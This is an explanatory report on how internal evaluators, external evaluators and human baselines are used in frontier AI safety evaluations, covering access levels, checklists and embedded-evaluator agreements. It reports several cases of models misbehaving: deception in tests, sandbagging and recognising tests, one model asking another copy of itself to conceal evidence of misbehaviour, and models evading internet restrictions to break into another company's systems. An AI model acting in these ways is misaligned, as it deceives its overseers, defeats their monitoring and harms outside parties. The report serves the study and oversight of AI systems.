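# Internal evaluators, external evaluators and human baselines in frontier AI safety evaluations

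## What are internal evaluators, external evaluators and human baselines for?

A frontier AI safety evaluation is a structured test of whether a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its day) has abilities that could lead to severe harm. Developers mainly test whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or do AI research without human direction. They use the results to decide what protections the model needs before the public or their own staff may use it.

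Evidence for that decision comes from several sources. Internal evaluators are members of the developer's staff who test its models and assess their risks. External evaluators are people or organizations outside the developer who run further tests or review the developer's claims. A human baseline is the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same tasks as the model, used as a reference for interpreting the model's score.

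### From a feared harm to a decision

A simplified, invented case shows how the parts fit together. A developer has trained a new model and fears that it could help a person with no scientific training make a known kind of biological weapon. That fear is too broad to test directly, so the developer's staff work through with biologists how such an attempt would go and where it would probably fail. This is called threat modelling. They conclude that a novice could find written instructions but would get stuck in the laboratory when an experiment failed and the instructions did not explain why. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's account of current practice, calls such an obstacle a bottleneck.

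The developer has also committed in advance to a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it will add safeguards or change its plans. In the invented case, the threshold is that the model can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. Real thresholds are similar. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, the "High" threshold for biology covers meaningful help to novices in creating known severe threats. The "Critical" threshold above it covers help to experts in developing new threats, or a model that completes the whole engineering cycle without people. Anthropic similarly distinguishes "CB-1" capabilities, which concern existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons, from "CB-2" capabilities, which concern novel ones.

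The next step is to test the model. The test that takes the least work compares the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model does consistently worse on biology questions, the evaluators can stop there. The model in this example does better, so they go on to test the bottleneck itself. They write a hundred questions, each describing a failed laboratory procedure and asking for the cause and the remedy.

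Evaluation results depend heavily on elicitation, which is the prompts, tools, computing budget and training that evaluators use to bring out a model's best performance. Evaluators make this effort because a determined attacker would too, and because users tend to discover better techniques in the months after a release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update*, for example, describes measuring everyday safety behaviour at the model's lowest reasoning settings, where most use happens, and dangerous capabilities at the highest. It calls the second result "an upper bound". OpenAI's Astra card has the better description, calling its evaluation results a lower bound because more prompting, further training or longer runs could bring out behaviour that the tests missed.

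The invented model scores 60%. The developer's staff must use this score and everything else they know to make a capability judgement, a conclusion about whether the model has reached the threshold. If they judge that it has, they then decide on safeguards. They might add filters that block dangerous biology requests, restrict who can use the model for advanced laboratory work, and guard the model's files more closely against theft.

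### What a score of 60% leaves open

The model's score of 60% on the hundred questions doesn't show how it compares with experts. If biologists with doctorates average 40% under comparable conditions, the model outperforms people who have the skill the novice lacks, and lack of expertise looks like a weak bottleneck. If the biologists average 85%, the model is a mediocre adviser.

OpenAI used experts' results to set the bars for its four tests of novice-level help in biology. For three of them, the bar was about the 80th percentile of a group of experts. For the test of tacit knowledge (the practical know-how that papers leave out), it was the experts' most common answer to each question. OpenAI calls such a bar an "indicative threshold". It applies to a single test, whereas a capability threshold describes what a model could do in the world.

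| Test | Expert bar | GPT-6 Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA, errors in published procedures (108 questions) | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (60 questions) | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench, errors in unpublished procedures (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

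Astra's highest unadjusted score, 63.33%, is below its threshold, while 48.44% on TroubleshootingBench is above the mark that 12 independent experts set. A score of 60% would pass only three of these four tests.

Another difficulty, visible in the last column of the table, is that developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal on a test looks like a wrong answer. If the invented model got 60 questions right, got 20 wrong and refused 20, OpenAI's deliberately cautious method of counting refusals as successes would raise its score from 60% to 80%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, leaves refused questions out, which gives 60 out of 80, or 75%. Neither method measures how the model would have answered the questions it refused. That requires testing a version without the refusal training.

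Internal evaluators are usually best placed to judge whether 60% was the most the model could score, because they can use versions of the model that the public never sees, ask colleagues how the training went, and run the test again with a larger budget. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that evaluators work closely with the staff who do the final stages of training, because those staff know which techniques get the most from the model. External evaluators can do this too, but only if the developer gives them access.

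Internal evaluators also work for a company that wants to release the model. An external evaluator with no stake in the result can check both the elicitation and the comparison with people. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against "self-confirmation" as one reason for inviting outsiders in. But external evaluators vary in how independent they are. OpenAI offers to pay its outside assessors, and some of them decline the money. The payment never depends on the result.

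Deciding how to classify a model still takes judgement after its adjusted scores have been compared with the bars. Astra cleared three of the four bars after OpenAI adjusted for refusals, but the company suspected that two of those three tests had become too easy to be informative. It treated the model as High as a precaution, but said that laboratory studies with human participants might still change that conclusion.

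### Who the external evaluators are, and what they do

Some external evaluators are nonprofits, such as SecureBio, which tested GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it on November 17, 2026. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access on October 26, gave OpenAI its first findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13. The model scored about 61% on a virology test, nearly three times the expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio considered its finding about refusals more consequential. With OpenAI's outer filters switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, while earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. OpenAI had suggested ways to get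 the most out of the model, but SecureBio kept control of its own methods.

Specialist contractors sell expertise that a developer may lack or want to supplement. Irregular, a security firm, tested GPT-6 Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and Gray Swan tested whether hidden instructions in outside material could hijack the model. Governments also have their own testers. The UK AI Security Institute runs cyber ranges, which are practice networks where models can attempt attacks without harming anyone. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests on the institute's hardest range, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every one.

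An external evaluator's purpose depends more on its task than on its legal form. The examples so far all involve running tests, which is the most familiar task, but an outsider may instead review someone else's argument. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it first tried to train a copy to be as dangerous as possible. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to examine its methods and results over several weeks, and it changed the procedure in response. External evaluators can also contribute domain expertise. For GPT-5 and an earlier product, ChatGPT Agent, a panel of specialists tried biological scenarios they had devised on a version that refuses nothing, then scored how much its advice would help an expert and how much it would help a novice.

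In the invented case, a nonprofit might write its own troubleshooting questions and score the model on them. A reviewer might accept the 60% score but ask whether it supports the developer's conclusion. A virologist might point out that novices fail at an earlier step, which none of the hundred questions covers.

Buck Shlegeris, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, calls the first two activities fact generation and evidence analysis, and finds it odd that writers on AI auditing so often treat them as one. He argues that they require different skills and sees no obvious reason for one organisation to do both. He also suspects that companies will continue to supply most of the relevant facts. If he is right, even a careful reviewer's analysis will reflect any errors in the facts the developer provides.

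*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, from September 2026, shows what outsiders can do with public evidence alone. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 did not reach the CB-2 threshold. The reviewers agreed that this was probably right but criticised the grounds. The conclusion relied heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom had assessed help with chemical weapons. The reviewers also roughly estimated that human participants had two to ten times the model's resources on an RNA design task, so the model's score might have understated its ability. Anthropic had disclosed no outside check of its chemical and biological claims. The reviewers could identify the suspect test from public documents, but they could not rerun it with a bigger budget.

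### Two meanings of a split

A "split" between internal and external evaluators may mean a division of labour, in which each side does the part it does best, rather than a disagreement. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5 remained well below its human engineers at automated AI research. METR, a nonprofit that measures how much AI models can do on their own, ran external tests, and Anthropic reported the results as consistent with its conclusion. In September, Anthropic reported the same of METR's tests of Mythos 5.1.

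The other meaning is a difference of conclusion. The developer of the invented model might hold that 60% falls short of the threshold, because a novice could not turn the advice into successful laboratory work. An outside evaluator might try better prompts, get 75% and conclude that the model has crossed it. The two could also agree on the score for every question, and so on the 60%, but still reach different conclusions if only one of them thinks that troubleshooting is the novice's main obstacle. The review of Mythos 5.1 falls between agreement and dispute, since the reviewers accepted Anthropic's conclusion but had less confidence in the evidence behind it.

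### Ruling a capability out and showing that it is present

Evaluators can wrongly conclude that a model lacks a capability (a false negative) or that it has one (a false positive). A false negative puts a dangerous model into use without the protections it needs, while a false positive burdens a harmless model with unnecessary ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), for example, tells users that extra checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. Still, the Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may choose to examine too many models closely rather than too few, since missing a harmful capability is worse than running an unnecessary round of tests.

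Failing to rule out a capability is different from confirming it, and GPT-6 Astra's cyber evaluations produced both findings within a month. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. That level covers, among other things, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Without waiting for certainty, OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused any internal work with the model that did not meet them.

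By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the level. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, was weak evidence by itself because those flaws might have been in its training data. On one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore tested it on 20 newer flaws, and during that test it found and used two previously unknown ones. In separate assessments by experts, it built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

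A few verified successes of this sort can establish that a capability is present. Failures are harder to interpret, because the model might have succeeded with a prompt, tool or budget that the evaluators did not try. A failure is stronger evidence that the capability is absent when the test is easier than the real task. In one of its tests for the Critical biology threshold, OpenAI gave Astra laboratory measurements for about half of a set of altered proteins and asked it to predict the rest. Designing something new would be harder, so a low score (0.40, against a bar of 0.60) is some evidence that the model lacks the more dangerous skill, while a high score would have been much weaker evidence that the model has it.

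Ruling out dangerous capabilities also becomes harder as models improve. In June 2026 Anthropic still judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

For the invented model, an expert baseline of 85% would help to rule out the capability, provided that the evaluators had already tried better prompts, a larger budget and a version of the model without refusals. A baseline of 40% would remove one reason to think that a novice would fail, but it wouldn't show that a novice would succeed. The developer could then add safeguards as a precaution, or run a slower experiment comparing how novices perform in the laboratory with and without the model.

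## What can a developer's own evaluators see that outsiders cannot, and the reverse?

A developer's own evaluators can draw on model versions, training data and colleagues' knowledge that outsiders can access only with permission. Outsiders may have specialist knowledge and methods that the developer lacks. Gaps on either side can lead evaluators to misjudge a model's capabilities.

### Model versions, training data, time and budget

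The developer decides which version of the model each evaluator gets. Its own staff can test any checkpoint (a copy saved during training), including a "helpful-only" version without the training to refuse harmful requests. An outsider who tests only the release version may mistake refusal for inability and judge a dangerous model safe. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5 acted deceptively in about 4% of its trials and the helpful-only version in 28%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Those figures measure a tendency rather than an ability, but they are a reason not to assume that one version's results hold for another. The UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) asked for helpful-only versions early on. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, it also asked to be able to switch safeguards off and to fine-tune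 models (train them further on chosen examples).

The version can also change while outsiders are testing it. In November 2025, METR had two weeks to evaluate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. It received one checkpoint on November 4 and another on November 7. On November 11, OpenAI told METR that the second checkpoint was final. The next day, OpenAI said that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on November 14. OpenAI's own evaluators would probably have heard about the bug sooner.

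Access to the training data helps evaluators judge whether a high score reflects real ability. If the hundred questions were in the invented model's training data, its 60% would overstate its ability, and an outsider might wrongly place it above the threshold. Outsiders can reduce this risk by writing new questions, but they won't know which dangerous subjects the training data covered. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that any frontier developer had given evaluators more than general facts about its training data, such as which topics it had excluded.

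Staff also know which questions had faulty answer keys, which prompts failed, and how the model has misbehaved in everyday use inside the company. An outsider without that history may mistake a broken task for a limit of the model. During its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) learned from the company that the model had tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, something a set of test questions was unlikely to reveal.

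External evaluators usually get access to a model late and only briefly. Charnock and colleagues give the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate. Under the institute's early testing scheme, automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Work on tailored prompts and new attacks took one to two weeks, and thorough testing by experts could take several weeks. Less than a week therefore left time for little beyond automated tests. The institute had low confidence that such tests brought out a model's best performance, so finding nothing alarming was weak evidence that the model was safe.

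Evaluating a model late also limits how anyone can respond to a bad result. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it noted that if it had found serious risks, the best time to act would already have passed. The risks it was studying could come from theft of the model or its use inside OpenAI, both of which can happen before release.

The computing budget can matter as much as the time allowed. When the UK institute raised the budget on its cyber range from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59%. It was still rising at the largest budget, as OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out. An evaluator limited to the smaller budget would have underestimated the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists other obstacles for outsiders, including "crushingly low rate limits" on their queries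 and companies that substitute a weaker model at busy times without telling them. But a larger budget doesn't always help much. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million.

### Expertise, methods and a view across companies

AI developers may not employ people who know where a real attack would fail. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends outside help particularly for highly specialised or classified subjects. Government testers, for example, can use secret information about what hostile groups are attempting. This kind of knowledge can change a capability judgement without changing the score. A microbiologist might conclude that the hundred troubleshooting questions test ordinary laboratory competence, in which case 60% is weak evidence about weapons capability. A security specialist might conclude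 that a hacking exercise tests puzzle-solving more than the ability to break into real systems.

Outsiders who repeat a developer's experiment often find small errors in how the developer ran it, or find that slightly rewording the prompt changes the score. If they instead design their own test and reach the same conclusion as the developer, two kinds of evidence support that conclusion. The Forum cautions that outside methods vary in quality, and that few people have both skill at eliciting capabilities and deep knowledge of a field such as biology.

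Outside evaluators can examine unreleased models from several companies, whereas a developer's own staff generally cannot examine a rival's. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with the models' raw reasoning and private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) draws on all four. An evaluator with such access can tell whether a worrying result is specific to one company or common across the industry, although METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies in what it published.

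### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Charnock and colleagues divide an outsider's access into three parts: access to the model, which varies in depth; information about the model; and time.

With black-box access, an evaluator sends requests to the model and reads its responses. This access may still include much that the public doesn't get, such as earlier checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) and the option to turn off the filters around the model. Black-box access is enough to show that a model has a capability, but it is much less useful for showing that a model lacks one, since nobody can try every prompt.

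Grey-box access gives an evaluator a limited view of a model's internal workings, or limited control over them. It often includes log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next token. If a model gives a dangerous correct answer in 1% of attempts, an evaluator who asks 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it (0.99^100), while one with log-probabilities can read the 1% directly. This works best for short answers, because a model can complete a long task in many ways and adding up their probabilities is impractical. Grey-box access also includes fine-tuning. By training a copy of the model on suitable examples, an evaluator can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed, so a low score after fine-tuning is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability.

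White-box access lets an evaluator read and change a model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing text. The evaluator can also use gradients, which measure how a small change in one part of the model affects its output, and retrain the model towards an objective they design. These techniques can reveal abilities and intentions that never appear in the model's answers, but most of the evidence for these techniques comes from models that anyone can download. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model.

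Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope and say that it mostly amounts to asking a machine whether it is safe. That criticism is fair for tests of honesty or intentions but less fair for capability tests, because a working cyberattack is good evidence of capability even if nobody has looked inside the model.

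### Access levels AL1 to AL3

The second part of the scheme, information, covers the training data, how the developer sets up the model for use, its internal evaluations and its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues combine information with model access and time to define three access levels. They match each level to a standard in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining the term in detail.

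| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, including checkpoints, a helpful-only version, chain of thought and a switch for the filters | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, and the filters' responses | Adds activations, gradients, custom training objectives and full access to the filters |
| Information | Outline of training topics, the model's standing instructions, the developer's statements about its own tests, and details of safeguards | Adds usage settings and a detailed account of the developer's test methods | Adds the make-up of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, and rules for staff access |
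| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates or low-risk models | Large gains in capability | Large gains where the release decision depends on the results |
| Matching standard in the EU code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

The match with the EU code is the researchers' interpretation, and they expect the levels to change as practice changes. The table is still useful for checking what outsiders have received. The testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far too short to qualify for AL1. METR had three weeks with GPT-5, or about 15 business days.

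A developer can't fully make up for limiting one kind of access by offering more of another. Full details of the training data won't reveal a hidden trigger that shows up only in the activations, and a large set of internal reports is little use to an evaluator with three days to read them. Charnock and colleagues think frontier developers could provide AL2 now.

### The GPT-5 assurance checklist

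METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 illustrates why an outsider may need inside information to interpret even its own score. METR estimated that the model had a time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes, meaning that it would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person that long. The estimate for its predecessor, o3, was 1 hour 30 minutes. METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to mislead them strategically about its abilities, or to keep itself running outside human control.

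The score supports those conclusions only if the model was really trying and METR had the right tools. METR therefore sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about facts that only the company knew. OpenAI's published summary groups the answers under the assumptions that METR needed to make:

- Training had not made the results misleading. OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, and had not directly trained the model to hide bad intentions in its reasoning.
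- GPT-5 was not a sudden leap in the ability to deceive evaluators or sabotage research. OpenAI said that the measured capabilities fitted the trend expected from the computing power used in training, and that it had no particular reason to think the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume.
- OpenAI's staff had no evidence that contradicted METR's results. The company said it knew of none, and knew of no prompting method or internal tool that would drastically improve the model's performance.

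If the first answer had been wrong, the model's innocent-looking reasoning would have been poor evidence that it was trying. METR could also have badly underestimated what OpenAI's staff could do with the model if the last answer had been wrong, even if its measurement of 2 hours 15 minutes was correct.

METR could check part of this for itself, because OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning in some tests. An automated monitor reviewed 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. For the rest, METR had to take the company's word. In November 2025, when it used a longer version of the checklist for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR stated that it had not independently verified the answers. Outsiders can't check the questions in full either, because METR redacted the checklist's exact wording, as its staff member Lucas Sato has explained.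 He said that no redaction affected the conclusions.

According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. That seems reasonable, since a specific written statement is better than an unspoken assumption and gives someone with deeper access a claim to test later. But METR's judgement was only partly independent, because OpenAI supplied several of the premises that connected METR's measurements to the conclusion.

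Inside information became more important a year later. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol varied so much depending on how METR treated cheating that it didn't consider any figure robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other test scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of competing models.

### Models that recognise a test

While reading GPT-5's reasoning, METR's staff found that the model sometimes considered whether it was being tested and changed its approach accordingly. Once it correctly named the METR task it was working on. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It can make test results misleading, because a model could deliberately underperform on a capability test (sandbagging) or behave better than usual on a test of behaviour.

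Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by letting it understand that high scores might lead its developer to remove the knowledge being tested or block its release. The model scored 100% on two versions of the test and 99.6% on another, so it hid little or none of its ability there. Yet its reasoning showed at least moderate signs of recognising a test in 52% of those samples, compared with none of the comparison samples. The model may have answered honestly because it suspected a test of honesty, so the scores are weaker evidence of how it would behave when it suspected nothing.

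Other experiments suggest that recognising a test does affect a model's behaviour. In work with OpenAI on o3, Apollo removed passages in which the model reasoned about being tested, and the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When Apollo inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Both experiments required editing the model's reasoning, which ordinary black-box access doesn't allow.

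Reading the reasoning won't catch every case, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. The most telling figures in Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) come from Anthropic's own study of Claude Mythos Preview, which found written signs of recognition in 0.8% of cases and, by examining activations, unwritten signs in 6.5%. When Anthropic's staff suppressed, in two models, the internal patterns linked to recognising a test, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat. Internal and external evaluators both face models that recognise tests, but so far developers' staff have had better means of dealing with it. Apollo wants outsiders to have equivalent access unless the developer can show that they don't need it. As an external evaluator, Apollo would benefit from that rule, but the evidence for it comes largely from developers' own work.

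An early method for measuring whether models recognize evaluations asked them to sort transcripts into tests and real use, and found that they often could. It was unclear whether the results would hold for other prompts and collections of transcripts, so *EvalDetectBench* (2026) provides a test that lets others vary both. METR has warned that a better-behaved model could be more worrying than a worse-behaved one if it has learned to avoid detection. METR doesn't think conventional testing before release can establish whether a model has done so, because that would require deep access to the developer's systems.

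### Does outside testing complement internal work or correct it?

The Frontier Model Forum argues that outside assessments complement internal safety work but do not replace it, because internal teams have deep knowledge of their systems and how they built them. The best support for this view is how much help outsiders need. OpenAI now gives evaluators guidance on getting the strongest performance from its models. It also asks them to run at least a baseline with Codex, its own coding agent, because results depend heavily on the harness, the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a long task. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges when the harness condensed earlier material to preserve what mattered, so an outsider whose harness lacked that feature would have underestimated the model.

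OpenAI's playbook also recommends that evaluators state which claim they are testing: what a model can do at its best, how it compares with another model, or how well its safeguards resist attack. A standard harness is fair for a comparison but may be too weak to find a model's limits. The playbook recommends calling the score a lower bound if performance is still rising when the budget runs out.

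But the developer's advice isn't always best. METR's preliminary estimate of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon was under an hour with the Codex harness, compared with about 2 hours 40 minutes with METR's own. The task sets were not identical, so the exact gap means little, but an evaluator who used only the Codex harness might have thought the model much less capable.

The argument against leaving evaluation to insiders is about incentives as well as skill. Tlaie and Farrell argue that organisational habits and commercial priorities constrain internal reviews, and point out that EU law already requires outside audits of very large online platforms and outside assessment of high-risk medical devices. Without falsifying anything, staff at a company that wants to release a model may stop looking for better prompts once the score is comfortably low, or publish only their most favourable runs.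 Habits can also lead staff to miss problems they have every reason to look for. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe how a METR employee with inside access spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. This tested safeguards rather than a model's capabilities, but it is direct evidence that knowing a system well doesn't guarantee finding its faults.

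Outsiders have incentives too. METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that it left out of its *Frontier Risk Report* some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, though it stands by its conclusions. The Forum is right that outsiders can't do the developer's job without the developer's knowledge. That is a reason for the developer to share what it knows, but it doesn't justify leaving the developer's judgement unchecked.

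### Security and staffing objections

Wider access carries security risks. An evaluator with log-probabilities may be able to work out details of a model's design, and one with enough white-box access might reconstruct parts of the model. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version to assist with a cyberattack, and a leaked list of weaknesses in the filters would help anyone trying to get past them. Evaluators who work for several developers may also unintentionally pass one company's methods to another.

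Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with methods that other industries already use. The developer can keep the model on its own servers and let evaluators run approved kinds of analysis through a controlled connection. It can give evaluators accounts that expire, limit each person's access to what their task requires, record what they do, and have them sign confidentiality agreements. It can keep especially sensitive documents in a supervised reading room. More ambitious technical solutions are less ready. Secure enclaves, which let parties compute on data without revealing it to each other, require everyone to be online at the same time, and such tools are inefficient for very large computations.

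External evaluators also need to keep their tests from the developer, because questions lose their value if they end up in training data. The UK institute has asked for guarantees that developers won't log its tests. OpenAI gave METR a connection for viewing the reasoning of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but did not commit to retaining no data.

The staffing objection is that someone has to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors, and the people best able to do so are usually busy preparing the release. Standard contracts and a single coordinator would reduce this work but not eliminate it. A month of testing can also delay a release, or leave outsiders with results for a model that the developer has since changed. To save time, the UK institute prepares and reviews its tests before the model arrives. It has also considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar model, but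 it describes how similar the two must be as an open scientific problem.

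## On what terms do outside evaluators work and publish?

An evaluator can be independent of a developer in some respects but not others. Suppose the nonprofit testing the invented model pays its own costs, writes its own questions and draws its own conclusions, but has signed a contract that lets the developer stop its report. The public may then see only the reports that favor the developer. To judge an evaluator's independence, a reader needs to know who chose it, who pays it, who decides what it examines, whether the developer may refuse it information, who controls the wording of its report, and whether the developer may cut, delay or block that report. The reader also needs to know whether the evaluator may disclose these terms.

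An outside evaluator that refuses developers' money can still depend on them for access to models. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and turns down donations from employees of frontier developers. But it makes heavy use of free access to the companies' models, and it can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer agrees.

Control over publication can range from a veto to a right to correct errors. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses part of Anthropic's August risk report, the company's published argument about how much risk its models pose. Anthropic could veto publication of the review or remove any passage from it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes in response to its comments without altering their conclusions. An unused veto still matters because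 evaluators know about it as they write, and because readers never learn of the reviews that a developer has blocked.

A redaction right lets the developer remove specified information but not suppress the whole report. How much this restricts an evaluator depends on what the developer may remove. SecureBio shows developers its reports before publication so they can identify confidential business information. Anthropic had a wider right over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could remove any non-public information. In return, METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had used the right and whether any findings depended significantly on the removed information.

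For its *Frontier Risk Report* on four AI companies, METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made small corrections and additions in response. Under some earlier arrangements, METR needed a company's approval to publish.

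However, a company could still leave the project without the public finding out, until it approved the disclosure of any facts. Readers therefore can't know whether any company left because it disliked its private report. METR also mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, so some supporting details were removed without notice. METR says it let companies leave silently, and was slow to contest redactions, partly to protect its relationships with them.

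### From remote testing to embedded evaluators

Before 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested a model by sending it requests over the internet shortly before its release. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. It also controlled one of the main places where the results appeared, its own system cards. In *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's collection of companies' answers about safety, OpenAI said that these cards report outside findings "where possible and relevant".

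Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a nearly finished model is not enough, because many risks depend as much on the company's procedures and controls as on the model. Apollo's main example is an incident in which OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that testing the final version couldn't have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

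By then a few evaluators had worked inside the companies. The METR employee had spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026, and METR and Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating the Hugging Face incident. Charnock and colleagues report in their paper on embedded assessments that the investigators at OpenAI could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

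In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and said Anthropic was committing to this regardless of what the others did. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

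Companies including Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains a looser promise to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that promise without giving them the same access as employees, and this difference became important in November.

Remote testing did not stop. METR's *Updates* lists a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, ten days after Altman's pledge.

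### The Anthropic and OpenAI agreements

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff members received company equipment and workspace. Their access to internal tools and systems is nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. METR can now publish its conclusions without Anthropic's consent, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, although Anthropic can still require some redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

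OpenAI instead gave four organisations separate tasks, with access limited to what each task required, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16. The organisations were Apollo; METR; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave; and Goodfire, a company that studies the models' internal workings. All four may publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

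| Agreement | Task and length | Access | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks across the company; six people, ongoing | Internal tools and systems, nearly on a par with Anthropic's risk team | METR publishes; Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it; six people, four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; discussions with approved staff | Two public reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
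| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward); a second assessment, of monitoring, agreed provisionally | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's general terms on redaction and delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour; six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | One public report; OpenAI can ask for redactions; no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
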